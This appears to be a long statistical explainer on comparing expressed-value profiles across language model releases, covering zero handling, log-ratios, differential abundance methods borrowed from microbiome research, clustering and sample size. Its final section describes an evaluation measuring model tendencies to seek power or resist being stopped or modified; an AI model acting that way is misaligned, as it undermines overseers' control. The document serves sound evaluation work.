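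Tang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of zero. A *rounded zero* stands for an amount too small to show up, as when a household that drinks occasionally buys no alcohol during the week of a spending survey. An *essential zero* is a true absence, and replacing it with a small number adds false information. Most zeros in value profiles are probably rounded, since a model that expressed a value in one conversation out of 10,000 could well express it again. If one labeller's list has no entry for a value, its zero isn't a measurement, and the value should be left out of both profiles. When a privacy filter drops the rarest labels, as in the 2025 Claude data, a missing label may have occurred a few times or not at all.

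Merging rare values into broader ones is the simplest remedy. For its 2026 comparison, Anthropic sorted the 3,307 values by hand into 339 groups of similar meaning. Merging loses detail, because a group's total stays the same if one value in it doubles while an equally common one disappears.

A **pseudocount** is a small number, often 0.5 or 1, that the analyst adds to every count. Its size can change which value appears to have shifted more. Suppose that, in two equally large samples, value A goes from 0 mentions to 3 and value B goes from 10 to 60. With a pseudocount of 0.5, A rises sevenfold (3.5/0.5) and B rises 5.8-fold (60.5/10.5). With a pseudocount of 1, A rises fourfold and B rises 5.5-fold. With a pseudocount of 0.01, A rises 301-fold. Chance could easily produce 0 mentions in one sample and 3 in the other, so the data hardly support any claim about A.

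Unequal sample sizes make this worse. Huang and colleagues had 301,753 subjective conversations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and only 9,218 from Claude 3 Opus. If a value appeared in neither sample, adding 0.5 to both counts would make it look 33 times as common in Opus.

**Multiplicative replacement** gives each absent value a small share δ and shrinks all the other shares by the same factor, so that the total is still 1. This preserves the ratios between the values that did appear, whereas a pseudocount of 0.5 turns B's sixfold rise into a 5.8-fold one. A common choice for δ is 65% of the smallest amount the measurement could have detected. This works when few values are absent. But in a pool of 1,000 conversations with 4,000 mentions, 2,000 of the 3,307 values might be absent. At 0.65 of a mention each, the replacements would add up to 1,300 mentions, or nearly a third of the profile.

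**Draws from a Dirichlet posterior** show how uncertain the replaced value is. The Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over compositions. The analyst combines the observed counts with a *prior*, which here works like adding a pseudocount to each value, to get a *posterior*, which describes the compositions that remain plausible. Every draw from the posterior has only positive parts, so the analyst can transform each one and examine the spread of the results. Tang and colleagues describe ALDEx, a 2013 method for genetic data that uses a prior of 0.5 in this way.

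For value A, the middle 95% of draws for the ratio of the new rate to the old one run from 0.87 to about 6,600 with a prior of 0.5, and from 0.66 to about 160 with a prior of 1. The upper limit depends almost entirely on the prior, but both ranges include 1, so under either prior A may not have changed. Using a single pseudocount would have hidden this uncertainty. Averaging the posterior into one profile also hides it, since with a prior of 0.5 this is the same as adding 0.5 to every count.

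### Comparing the replacement methods

Tang and colleagues compared eleven ways of filling in zeros. They took counts of 3,937 microbial genes in 89 rabbits, a data set with no zeros, and selected subsets of 50 to 1,400 genes. In every second gene they replaced the lowest counts with zeros, from the bottom 5% to the bottom 80%. They could then measure how far each method's replacements were from the true counts, in Aitchison distance, and how much the replacements distorted the covariances between genes.

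*Log-ratio singular value decomposition* was the most dependable method, though no method was best throughout. It finds a few patterns that explain most of the variation across samples and replaces the zeros with values that fit those patterns. Multiplicative replacement did reasonably well when there were few zeros, but it created artificial correlations by giving every zero in a gene the same value, and it sometimes produced rows of negative numbers. Replacing zeros with 1 and a method based on the Dirichlet distribution were among the less accurate approaches. Several complex methods often failed to produce a result, especially with many genes.

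This ranking probably doesn't carry over to value profiles. In the experiment, a zero could stand for a large count, because each gene had a different threshold and some genes had counts in the tens of thousands. Replacing such a zero with 1 gives a number that is far too low. In an unfiltered value profile, a zero means that the labeller found the value nowhere in the sample, so a number near 1 is much more reasonable. The best-performing method also learns from patterns across many samples, so it has almost no data to learn from when an analyst has only one profile for each of two versions.

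Very small replacement values for missing counts badly distort results once an analyst takes logarithms. One method estimated most of the missing counts well but scored poorly because a few of its estimates were tiny. Rounding those up to whole numbers sharply improved its scores.

### How many conversations to pool

Small counts are a problem even without zeros. Counts of 1 and 2 give a log-ratio of 0.69, which looks like a twofold difference, but Tang and colleagues point out that it mostly reflects sampling noise. Log-ratios are unreliable for a single conversation because it contains about four mentions, too few to cover five categories, so at least one category must be zero. The log-ratios would then depend mainly on the number substituted for zero, and averaging over thousands of conversations would not remove the error.

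The analyst should therefore add up the mentions across many conversations and then transform the totals. A reasonable minimum for a log-ratio is 100 mentions of a value, at which point chance typically changes the count by about 10%. The table shows how many conversations it takes to reach that minimum at each level of the Claude tree, at 4.0 mentions per conversation.

| Level of the tree | Average mentions per part in 1,000 conversations | Conversations needed for an average of 100 |
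|---|---|---|
| 5 categories | 800 | 125 |
| 26 clusters | 154 | 650 |
| 266 clusters | 15 | 6,650 |
| 3,307 values | 1.2 | about 83,000 |

These figures are averages, and some categories and values are much rarer than others. Personal values, the smallest category, need about 225 conversations. A value that appears in 0.04% of conversations needs 250,000, which is most of the 2025 sample, and three quarters of the values are rarer than that. The figures are also based on treating mentions as independent. Values in the same conversation tend to occur together, so real pools should be larger.

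With 300,000 conversations per version, an analyst could make 30 pools of 10,000. That is enough to use log-ratios for the five categories, the 26 clusters and many of the 266 narrower clusters, but not for most individual values. For those, it is better to compare conversation rates directly, because a rate can be zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

### Powers instead of logarithms

Greenacre proposes a transform that accepts zeros as they are. It relies on (*x*^λ − 1)/λ approaching ln *x* as the power λ shrinks towards zero. For a share of 0.1, whose logarithm is −2.30, the expression gives −1.75 when λ is 0.25 and −2.28 when λ is 0.01. For a share of zero, it gives the finite values −4 and −100.

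The *chiPower transformation* raises every share to the power λ and rescales each profile so that it adds up to 1. It then divides each value by the square root of its average across all the profiles, a step it borrows from a method called correspondence analysis. Writing *y* for a rescaled number and *ȳ* for that value's average, the result is

*z* = (1/λ)(√*D* × *y*/√*ȳ* − 1).

As λ approaches zero, the results approach centred log-ratios, apart from a constant shift for each value. If the data contain zeros, the choice of λ has to be a compromise, because a very small λ turns each zero into a huge negative number.

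To find a good compromise, Greenacre set every count below 20 in the same rabbit data to zero, which affected 7.1% of the table. He then compared the distances between rabbits under chiPower with log-ratio distances calculated after replacing the zeros. The best match came at a power of 0.22, close to a fourth root, with a correlation of 0.997 between the two arrangements of the rabbits. Untransformed shares reached a correlation of 0.891 on the complete data. Dropping genes also changed the results very little at this power. In a second data set, from people with and without Crohn's disease, 28.8% of the counts were zeros and the best power was 0.25.

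Zeros can cause problems here too. Greenacre chose the power by comparison with log-ratios, which required replacing the zeros, and in the Crohn's data the best power depended on how he replaced them. When the aim is prediction, though, an analyst can choose the power that predicts best, without replacing any zeros. With a power of 0.28, Greenacre predicted who had Crohn's disease from 14 types of bacteria with 78.6% accuracy in cross-validation. A log-ratio model needed 19 types to reach 79.2%.

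ChiPower is a good choice for showing which of many weeks, languages or model versions have similar profiles, particularly when the list of values is long and full of zeros. It is less useful for showing what changed, because a change in a chiPower number can't be read as a multiple, the way a log-ratio change of 1.10 can be read as a tripling. It also doesn't prevent false falls in unchanged values. Applied to the two invented profiles with a power of 0.25, it gives a rise of 0.81 for protective values and falls of 0.24 to 0.26 for the three groups that the model expresses as often as before.

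## Can shares alone show which values changed?

Shares alone can't show which values changed. In the invented example, the same new shares could arise if protective mentions tripled, if all other mentions fell by two thirds, or if something in between happened. Each of the last three columns below produces shares of 33.3%, 25%, 16.7% and 25%.

| Mentions per 1,000 conversations | Old version | New version, if protective mentions tripled | New version, if the total stayed the same | New version, if the other groups fell by two thirds |
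|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | 400 | 400 | 333 | 133 |
| Epistemic | 300 | 300 | 250 | 100 |
| Social | 200 | 200 | 167 | 67 |
| Protective | 100 | 300 | 250 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 400 |

A larger sample doesn't help. Ten million conversations would pin down the shares to several decimal places, and all three columns would still fit them. The number of mentions is the share multiplied by the total, so for any value

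change in log mentions = change in log share + change in log total.

The log share of protective values rose by ln 2.5, or 0.916. If the total grew by a fifth, that adds 0.182, and the sum of 1.099 means protective values tripled. If the total fell to 400, that subtracts 0.916, and protective values didn't change. The shares contain no information about the total. *Robust Differential Abundance Test in Compositional Data* (Wang, 2022) opens with the extreme case, in which everything doubles and the shares stay the same.

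*Scale Reliant Inference* (Nixon, Letourneau and colleagues, 2022) proves this formally. When a question depends on the total and the data don't reveal it, every estimator is biased, and none is guaranteed to approach the truth as the sample grows. The shares alone rule out no answer about how much the amount of one part changed, so no confidence interval for that change has guaranteed coverage. These limits don't apply to the ratio of two values, because the total cancels. Anything else requires an assumption about the total or an outside measurement of it.

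### Assuming that most things stayed the same

Microbiome researchers, who study communities of microbes such as those in the human gut, have argued about this question at length. A sequencing machine reads some of the DNA in a sample, and the number of reads depends on the machine and the preparation, not on how many microbes were there. *Beyond Normalization* (Nixon, Gloor and Silverman, 2024) gives an example with one microbe in two communities, only one of which received a drug. The microbe accounts for 2,000 of 3,000 reads without the drug and 5,000 of 10,000 with it, so its read count is higher in the treated community but its share falls from two thirds to a half. If the untreated community contained 12,000 of these microbes, the treated one might contain 22,500 or 7,000, depending on its total size.

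Some laboratories measure the total separately, for instance by flow cytometry, which counts cells as they pass through a laser beam. That takes money and effort, so most studies skip it, and many rely on the assumption that most species didn't change.

ANCOM, a method from 2015, compares the log-ratio of every pair of species between two groups of samples. It flags a species if its ratios to more than half of all the species have changed. In the invented example, the ratios between protective values and the other three groups changed, but the ratios among those three did not, so ANCOM would flag only protective values. On a long list of values, though, it would have to test millions of pairs. Its successor, ANCOM-BC, instead estimates the distortion caused by the unknown total and removes it.

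LinDA (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2021) is a faster method based on the same principle. Its three steps are easy to follow by hand.

1. Compute the centred log-ratios in every sample, and fit a linear regression for each species that estimates how much its number differs between the groups. In the invented example, these differences are −0.275 for practical, epistemic and social values and +0.824 for protective ones.
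2. Find the most common difference, here −0.275. If most species didn't change, this number is the distortion, so subtract it from all of them. The results are 0, 0, 0 and 1.099.
3. Calculate a p-value for each corrected difference, and adjust for the number of tests.

Since 1.099 is ln 3, LinDA has recovered the tripling exactly. But if protective mentions had stayed at 100 and the other three groups had fallen by two thirds, LinDA's input would be the same, so it would give the same answer and be wrong about all four groups.

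Wang's robust differential abundance test doesn't use logarithms, so it avoids the problem with zeros. It checks whether each share rose or fell, assumes the unchanged parts moved in the direction of the median change, and flags any part that moved the other way. It then removes the flagged parts, rescales the rest to a new total, and repeats. In the example, three shares fell and the protective share rose, so the test removes protective values. The remaining three have the same proportions as before, so the procedure stops.

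Wang also proves that if the stable parts are unknown, this requires more than half of the list to have kept the same proportions to one another. That means at least three of the five top-level Claude categories, or at least 1,654 values in the full list. With half or fewer, two different sets of parts can each look like the stable one and give contradictory results. Even when more than half qualify, the shares can only show that these parts moved together. Nobody can check from the shares whether they stood still, so that has to be assumed.

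An analyst who knows that one part is stable can measure everything against it instead of using the majority rule. Some methods search the data for such a reference by looking for parts whose ratios to most others changed little, so they still rely on the majority assumption. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the problem isn't well defined without some assumption, and that some studies support many small changes rather than a few large ones. They say they want to find good candidates for further experiments.

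### Treating the total as unknown

A different approach treats the total as unknown and includes that uncertainty in the result. Researchers who worked on log-ratio methods helped develop it. Gregory Gloor helped create ALDEx2, a popular tool that uses centred log-ratios, and Justin Silverman had earlier built balances on the evolutionary tree of gut bacteria.

ALDEx2 originally drew many plausible sets of shares from a Dirichlet posterior, applied the centred transform to each, compared the groups and averaged the results. In *Scale Reliant Inference*, Nixon and colleagues showed that using this method to answer questions about amounts assumes the total is exactly one divided by the geometric mean of the shares. In the invented example, this implies that total mentions fell by about 9%, whereas they rose by 20% in the first version of events and fell by 60% in the last.

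More data can increase the share of false findings. Nixon and colleagues simulated 20 species, four of which changed, and analysed them with ALDEx2 and with DESeq2, a tool for gene activity. With as few as 20 samples, over 60% of the findings were false. With more samples, the figure reached 80% because the tools flagged every species. Intervals from a small sample may be wide enough to cover the error in the assumed total, but they narrow around the wrong number as the sample grows. Applying such a tool to 300,000 conversations is therefore risky.

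Their remedy is a *scale model*, a probability distribution for the total. For each set of shares, the program draws a total, multiplies the two to get amounts, and then compares the groups. Suppose an analyst of the four value groups is 95% sure that the new total is between half and double the old one. Even with perfect knowledge of the shares, the 95% range for the new amount of protective values is then 1.25 to 5 times the old amount, and the range for practical values is 0.42 to 1.67 times. The analyst can report that protective values rose, but can't tell whether practical values rose or fell.

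The result still depends on the range the analyst chose. If the total had fallen to 400, which is outside that range, the reported rise would be false. A wider range is more likely to include the true total but supports fewer conclusions. If the range runs from about a quarter to four times the old total, close to the range in a 2025 benchmark of these methods, even the rise in protective values becomes uncertain.

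### What the benchmarks found

Nearing, Douglas and colleagues (2022) state their main result in the title *Microbiome differential abundance methods produce different results across 38 datasets*. *Comparison study of differential abundance testing methods* used two large sets of gut samples from Parkinson's disease research. Between 78% and 92% of the bacterial genera were flagged by at least one method, 5% to 22% by at least half of the methods, and two genera by all of them.

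In *Elementary methods provide more replicable results in microbial differential abundance analysis*, Pelto, Auranen and colleagues (2024) ran 14 methods on 69 data sets from 53 studies of the human gut to see which give repeatable results. They split 57 data sets into random halves, five times each, and counted how often a finding from one half was significant in the same direction in the other. They also checked findings from one study against other studies of the same condition.

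| Method | Findings in the first halves | Repeated in the other half | Repeated in another study |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALDEx2, without a scale model | 1,788 | 79% | 40% |
| Logistic regression on presence or absence | 2,565 | 78% | 39% |
| t-test on log shares | 2,923 | 77% | 44% |
| Wilcoxon test on shares | 3,105 | 76% | 44% |
| LinDA | 2,873 | 72% | 43% |
| ANCOM-BC2 | 2,678 | 35% | 21% |

Simple tests did as well as the specialised methods or better. But a finding can be repeatable and still be false. If a rise in one species pushes down the share of another, the false fall appears in both random halves. Pelto and colleagues acknowledge that plain shares can mislead when totals differ between groups. They tried one mouse data set with measured totals, and tests on shares got the direction of change right about as often as the other methods. They call this check very limited.

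*Comparison of statistical methods for high-dimensional compositional data from flow cytometry* (Jeong, 2026) found that the log-ratio methods performed better than the others in a simulation. The simulation covered seven scenarios, each run 500 times, with 40 cell types in each sample and 50 or 200 samples per group. In the standard scenario, half of the cell types changed, and the limit for false discoveries was 5%.

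| Method | Real changes found, 50 per group | False discoveries, 50 per group | Real changes found, 200 per group | False discoveries, 200 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| edgeR, a tool for gene activity | 97.7% | 3.4% | 100% | 5.7% |
| Centred log-ratios with a linear model | 97.4% | 2.7% | 100% | 2.9% |
| ANCOM-BC2 | 66.7% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 0.0% |

With large effects and 200 samples per group, edgeR's false discovery rate rose to 10.3%. ANCOM-BC2 almost never produced a false positive, but with small effects and 50 samples per group it detected only 5.6% of the real changes. When Jeong set a random tenth of the counts to zero, centred log-ratios detected only 22.0% of the real changes in the standard scenario with 50 samples per group, down from 97.4%.

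However, the design favoured the centred transform. Half of the changing cell types rose and half fell by matching amounts, so the geometric mean did not change and created no false falls. The changes in a new model release need not balance in this way. If a release mostly adds caution, the centred numbers for the other values fall, as they did in the four-group example.

In *Uncertainty Modeling Outperforms Machine Learning for Microbiome Data Analysis*, Konnaris, Saxena and colleagues (2025) used 30 real data sets for which laboratories had measured the total number of microbes. The standard methods, including LinDA and ANCOM-BC2, typically had false discovery rates of 75% or more, compared with almost zero for a scale model. This comparison may favor the scale model, because the researchers used their own statistical framework to determine the true changes. They also tested published machine-learning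 models that predict the total from the shares. On more than half of the new data sets, the predictions were worse than guessing the average.

The low error rate comes with a loss of sensitivity, which Dos Santos, Murariu and colleagues (2026) measured in *Not every gene is special*. They shuffled the group labels in 11 sequencing data sets 100 times, each time adding an artificial difference to about 5% of the genes or species. No tool had both few false discoveries and high sensitivity. In real breast cancer data, the newest version of ALDEx reported differences in 15,825 genes without a scale model and 4,437 with a wide one. With the same wide setting, ALDEx2 missed *ERBB2* and *KRAS*, two genes with known roles in cancer, despite a twofold difference. That setting, 0.5, was the default that Gloor and Silverman recommended with Nixon in 2024. *Not every gene is special*, which Gloor and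 Silverman also co-authored, suggests lower values for most purposes.

Some leading users of log-ratios have conceded the main criticism and changed their software. Others can still make the older argument that a log-ratio correctly answers a question about ratios. Nixon and colleagues agree with that, but they object when researchers compute a change relative to the geometric mean and report it as a change in amount.

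### Conversation logs have a total

Someone who studies a language model can count the conversations in its logs, while someone who studies gut bacteria has no equivalent total. The analyst can use mentions per 1,000 conversations to tell which of the three new versions in the first table is the real one, without assuming anything about most of the values. The analyst only has to select conversations the same way for both versions.

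This advantage disappears if the labeller always names about four values, as the 2025 labeller may have done, because the number of mentions is then arbitrary, like the number of reads from a sequencing machine. Marking each value on a list as present or absent is safer.

With labels of that kind, an analyst can model each conversation rate directly by *logistic regression*. For a value that appears in a fraction *p* of conversations, the simplest model is

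ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × version,

where version is 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one. The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the *odds*, and *b* is the change in the log odds. Between the two Sonnets, the rate for helpfulness fell from 24.0% to 22.3%, which takes the odds from 0.316 to 0.287. That gives a *b* of −0.096, or an odds ratio of 0.91. The analyst can add terms for the task or the language to compare similar conversations. Each value has its own regression, so a surge in caution can't drag down the estimate for clarity.

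Presence-or-absence regression performed well on the gut data, which is encouraging, though the samples there numbered in the dozens or hundreds. Another result from that field applies more directly to chat logs, where one user can contribute many conversations. When Zhou and colleagues simulated repeated samples from the same people and treated them as independent, false discoveries rose well above the target. A model that allowed for the repetition fixed this, and an analyst of chat logs needs the same precaution. If a value never appears in one version, its odds ratio has no finite estimate, but an exact test can still compare the two versions' counts.

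Known totals also let researchers check whether most values stayed the same. A new release may change everything at once, for instance if its developer rewrites the instructions on tone. Suppose 2,000 of the 3,307 values become 30% more common and the rest don't change. A method like LinDA would treat the 30% rise as the baseline and report that the other 1,307 values had fallen by 23%. Conversation rates would show the rise in the 2,000 directly. A simple test is to plot a histogram of the changes in log odds for all values, which should peak near zero if most values were stable.

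### Longer answers

A peak well above zero may simply mean that the new version writes longer answers, which can express more values and so raise all the conversation rates at once.

The rates don't all rise by the same factor. As a rough model, suppose a value appears at random, on average *k* times per 1,000 words. The chance that it appears at least once in *L* words is then 1 − e^(−*kL*/1000). The table shows the effect of doubling the model's text in a conversation from 300 to 600 words.

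| Average mentions per 1,000 words | Rate at 300 words | Rate at 600 words | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.9% | 25.9% | 86% |
| 5 | 77.7% | 95.0% | 22% |

The rarer value seems to have gained far more only because the common one was already close to 100%. Converting each rate *p* to −ln(1 − *p*) corrects for this ceiling, and both values then double. The correction is approximate because real mentions tend to cluster rather than arrive at random.

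Answer length also affects the choice of denominator. In another invented example, both versions have 1,000 conversations. The new version writes 400-word answers instead of 200-word ones, and users ask fewer follow-up questions, so the number of answers drops from 3,000 to 2,000.

| Measure of caution | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions | 300 | 360 | +20% |
| Mentions per 1,000 conversations | 300 | 360 | +20% |
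| Mentions per 1,000 answers | 100 | 180 | +80% |
| Mentions per 1,000 words | 0.50 | 0.45 | −10% |
| Share of all mentions (4,000 old, 4,800 new) | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0% |

Caution rose a little, rose a lot, fell or stayed the same depending on the denominator, and every figure is correct. A publisher who chose the denominator after seeing this table could support almost any claim about how caution changed.

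An analyst should first report the rate without adjusting for answer length, because length is part of how the model behaves, and people who use the new version receive the longer answers with the extra warnings in them. The analyst should also report an adjusted figure beside it, from a regression that includes length. This figure estimates the difference between answers of equal length, which helps to explain a change.

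### Choosing a scale

The conversation rate is usually the best starting point for comparing two releases, since it needs no assumption about other values and corresponds to something a user would notice. Per-answer figures require labelling each answer separately. The 2025 Claude study labelled whole conversations, so these figures can't be calculated from its published results.

| Question | Scale |
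|---|---|
| In how many conversations does a user meet caution? | Conversation rate |
| How likely is a single reply to express caution? | Fraction of answers that express it |
| Is the writing itself more densely cautious? | Mentions per 1,000 words |
| Does the model express more values of every kind? | All mentions per conversation, alongside answer length |
| How much of everything the model expresses is caution? | Mention share |
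| Has caution grown relative to clarity? | Log-ratio of the two |

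## How large must a change be before a sample can show it?

The 1.7-point fall in helpfulness between the two Sonnets is about sixteen standard errors by the usual formula. That formula assumes conversations are independent, which is wrong if some people have dozens of them. An analyst who ignores this will overestimate, sometimes greatly, what a sample can show.

### The chi-square test and its residuals

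Huang and colleagues used a *chi-square test* to find which values go with which tasks. The analyst makes a table of counts, with values in the rows and tasks in the columns, then compares the observed count *O* in each cell with *E*, the count expected if values and tasks were unrelated. *E* is the row total times the column total, divided by the grand total. The chi-square statistic is the sum of (*O* − *E*)²/*E* over all cells, and a large sum is evidence of a relationship somewhere in the table.

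To find out where, Huang and colleagues calculated an *adjusted Pearson residual* for each cell:

*r* = (*O* − *E*) / √( *E* (1 − *p*_row)(1 − *p*_column) ),

where *p*_row and *p*_column are the row's and the column's shares of the grand total. If values and tasks are unrelated, *r* follows a standard normal distribution, so it lies beyond ±1.96 only 5% of the time.

The columns can also be two versions of a model. Suppose a labeller finds 20,000 mentions of values in 5,000 conversations with each version, and caution accounts for 1,000 of them in the old version and 1,100 in the new one. The expected count, *E*, is 1,050 for both. The residual for the new version is 50/√(1,050 × 0.9475 × 0.5), or 2.24, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.025.

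Huang and colleagues also use residuals to rank associations. They call the association between "historical accuracy" and the analysis of controversial historical events (residual 24.55) stronger than the one between "creative collaboration" and science fiction writing (20.73). This ranking is doubtful because a residual, like a p-value, doesn't measure the size of an effect. With ten times as many conversations and the same proportions, every residual would be 3.2 times as large. A common pairing also gets a larger residual than a rare one with the same relative excess.

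### Several labels in one conversation

The chi-square test assumes that every count in the table is an independent observation, but in a table of pooled labels, each conversation contributes about four labels.

The effect on the results depends on how the labels are distributed across conversations. In the extreme case, all the practical mentions would be in 31 of every 100 conversations, with four in each. The 20,000 mentions would then contain no more information about practical values than 5,000 yes-or-no answers. The true variance of the practical share would be four times what the test assumes, and the standard error would be twice as large. For a single value, which appears at most once per conversation, the test instead overstates the variance. If every conversation had exactly four labels, it would do so by about 23% for helpfulness.

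Survey researchers have the same problem with questions that tell people to choose all the answers that apply. Loughin and Scherer (1998), in *Testing for Association in Contingency Tables with Multiple Column Responses*, studied a survey in which 262 Kansas livestock farmers named their main sources of veterinary information from a list of five. The farmers gave 453 answers. To test whether the answers varied with education, Loughin and Scherer modified the chi-square test to allow for the overlap.

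Agresti and Liu (1999), in *Modeling a Categorical Variable Allowing Arbitrarily Many Category Choices*, found a flaw in this solution. The modified statistic is 20.85 (p = 0.049) when calculated from the sources that farmers chose, but 9.98 (p = 0.105) when calculated from the sources they didn't choose. Both tables describe the same answers, so whether the result is significant depends on which table is used. A simple alternative is to make a separate yes-or-no table for each source and add up their ordinary chi-square statistics, which gives 30.8 either way. Because the five tables come from the same farmers, the sum doesn't follow the usual chi-square distribution, so Agresti and Liu resampled farmers, keeping each farmer's answers together, to get a p-value of 0.062.

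Koziol and Bilder (2014), in *MRCV*, present software for tests of this kind, based on methods by Bilder and Loughin. In one example, 279 pig farmers answered two such questions, which gives twelve yes-or-no tables with a total chi-square of 64.03. Correcting for overlap reduces the total to 36.17 and the degrees of freedom from 12 to 6.8, so the twelve tables hold roughly as much information as seven independent ones.

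For value profiles, each value would have its own table, with the two versions in the columns and "present" and "absent" in the rows. The entries are then counts of conversations instead of mentions, so the ordinary chi-square test is valid again for any one value, as long as the conversations are independent.

### Several conversations from one user

A novelist who chats with a model every day about the same manuscript produces many similar conversations. The *design effect* is the factor by which this kind of clustering multiplies the variance:

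design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Here *m* is the number of conversations per user, and ρ, the *intraclass correlation*, measures how alike one user's conversations are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than conversations from different people, and 1 if all of a user's conversations give the same result. With ten conversations per user and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. This multiplies the standard error by the square root of 1.9, or about 1.4.

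The formula assumes that all users are equally active. When they aren't, *m* should be the sum of the squares of each user's conversation count, divided by the total number of conversations, which gives heavy users more weight. Suppose 5,000 conversations come from 2,500 people with one each and 25 people with 100 each. The average is about two per user, but *m* is 50.5. Even with a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 3.5, and the 5,000 conversations provide about as much information as 1,400 independent ones.

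Clustering can greatly increase the standard error, but the increase varies between benchmarks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured it for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks whose questions come in related groups. On DROP, which has several questions about each passage of text, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, a design effect of about 9. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates each maths problem into several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The design effect therefore has to be estimated from the data being analysed.

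Once an analyst has estimated the design effect, the quickest remedy is the Rao-Scott correction, which Rao and Scott (1987) discuss in *On simple adjustments to chi-square tests with sample survey data*. In its simplest form, it divides the chi-square statistic by an average design effect. In the caution example, the statistic comparing caution with all other mentions is 2.24², or 5.0. A design effect of 3 reduces it to 1.7 and raises the p-value from 0.025 to about 0.20. SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure* describes this version as the default, along with a second-order version that is more accurate when the design effect varies a lot across the table.

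A *Dirichlet-multinomial model* instead assumes that each user has their own mix of values. It draws these mixes from a Dirichlet distribution around the overall profile, then draws each user's mentions from that user's mix. It gives the same design effect formula, with *m* as the number of mentions per user, and ρ can be estimated from the data. But the model uses a single ρ for all values. It also makes the counts of any two values negatively correlated, so it fits poorly if, say, clarity and thoroughness tend to appear together.

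Resampling by user needs the fewest assumptions:

1. Draw users at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take all the conversations of each drawn user, with all their labels, and calculate the difference between the two versions.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

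This method keeps each label with its conversation and each conversation with its user, so it accounts for both kinds of dependence. If the same people used both versions, their habits partly cancel out in the difference, and the interval reflects that. The method needs many users and a way to tell which conversations came from the same user, but a privacy filter may have removed that information. A cruder solution is to sample only one conversation per user. The profile then describes what the average user gets, which can differ from the average conversation.

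### The smallest change a sample can detect

A difference is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true change is exactly that large, about half of all samples will show a smaller difference and miss it. For an 80% chance of detection, the true change has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The *minimum detectable change* is therefore 2.8 standard errors. For a value with conversation rate *p* and *n* conversations per version, it is

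2.8 × √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) × design effect / *n* ).

| Conversation rate | Conversations per version | Minimum detectable change, in points | As a fraction of the rate | With a design effect of 3, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.4% (helpfulness) | 5,000 | 2.4 | 10% | 4.1 |
| 23.4% | 100,000 | 0.53 | 2.3% | 0.92 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 1.2 | 24% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 100,000 | 0.27 | 5.5% | 0.47 |
| 0.04% | 100,000 | 0.025 | 63% | 0.043 |

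A design effect of 3 multiplies the minimum detectable change by √3, or about 1.7. Halving it takes four times as many conversations.

The last row is the most discouraging because three quarters of Claude's values are rarer than 0.04%. At that rate, about 40 of 100,000 conversations contain the value, and a comparison is likely to detect only a change of roughly 60% or more. The formula uses the old rate for both versions, but larger counts are noisier, so the actual limits are a fall of about 54% or a rise of about 73%. With a design effect of 3, the value would have to become more than twice as common for the change to be likely to show.

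An unwanted value such as dominance appears in about 0.01% of conversations. With 300,000 independent conversations per version, an analyst would have an 88% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. If the conversations are clustered enough to give a design effect of 3, the chance falls to 45%. Heavy clustering is quite likely for these values, because someone who finds a way past a model's safeguards will probably use it more than once.

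This calculation is most useful before analysts collect data, when they can still change the sample size. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, can do it with a formula or by simulation.

### Asking both versions the same questions

When a test has set questions, an analyst can give both versions the same ones and compare their answers to each. Some questions make any model cautious, and others make none cautious. These differences between questions add noise when the two versions get different questions, but largely cancel out when both get the same ones.

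Miller's formula for the number of questions needed is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/*K*_A + σ_B²/*K*_B) / δ²,

where δ is the smallest change the analyst wants to detect. The term ω² is the variance, from question to question, of the true difference between the versions. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances among each version's repeated answers to the same question, and *K*_A and *K*_B are the numbers of answers per question. Repeating questions therefore reduces only part of the noise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the minimum detectable change is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

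Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated these sources of noise for a very large number of model pairs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for a significant result if the analysis ignored the pairing. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduced it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helped so much because the variation in a model's own answers was usually larger than the variation between questions. Wang used only tests with right and wrong answers, so the gains could be different for expressed values.

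Deployment data don't allow this, since two versions don't normally answer the same conversation.

### Measuring a model that hasn't changed

Formulas for the standard error can leave out a source of noise. An analyst can check for this with a *null test*, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model, so the true difference is zero. The 95% interval for the difference should exclude zero in about one comparison in twenty. If it excludes zero much more often, the standard errors are too small.

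Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, built a set of test questions around this idea. The questions measure tendencies such as seeking power or accepting oversight, not values found in ordinary conversations, but the statistics are the same. Each *stem* is a question designed to reveal one tendency, and another language model rewrote it in six ways. Answers to the six paraphrases tend to agree, so Kaplan counted each stem as one independent observation and resampled whole stems to get confidence intervals.

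Thirty stems tested self-interest, meaning whether a model turns down resources or access that its task doesn't require. Another thirty tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified. A third set used 35 harmful requests from an existing benchmark, without paraphrases. A separate model, Llama-3.3-70B, classified each reply as aligned or not.

Kaplan ran null tests on 40 configurations, each a particular model with particular training and settings, by having every configuration answer every question twice. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, the 5% expected by chance. It excluded zero in 1 of 40 for oversight and in none for harmful requests.

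The models' randomness accounted for 73% to 96% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons, while the classifier accounted for only 2% to 16%. When the classifier rescored replies, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Asking more questions would therefore improve precision much more than using a better classifier. The design effect from the paraphrases ranged from 0.9 to 3.0.

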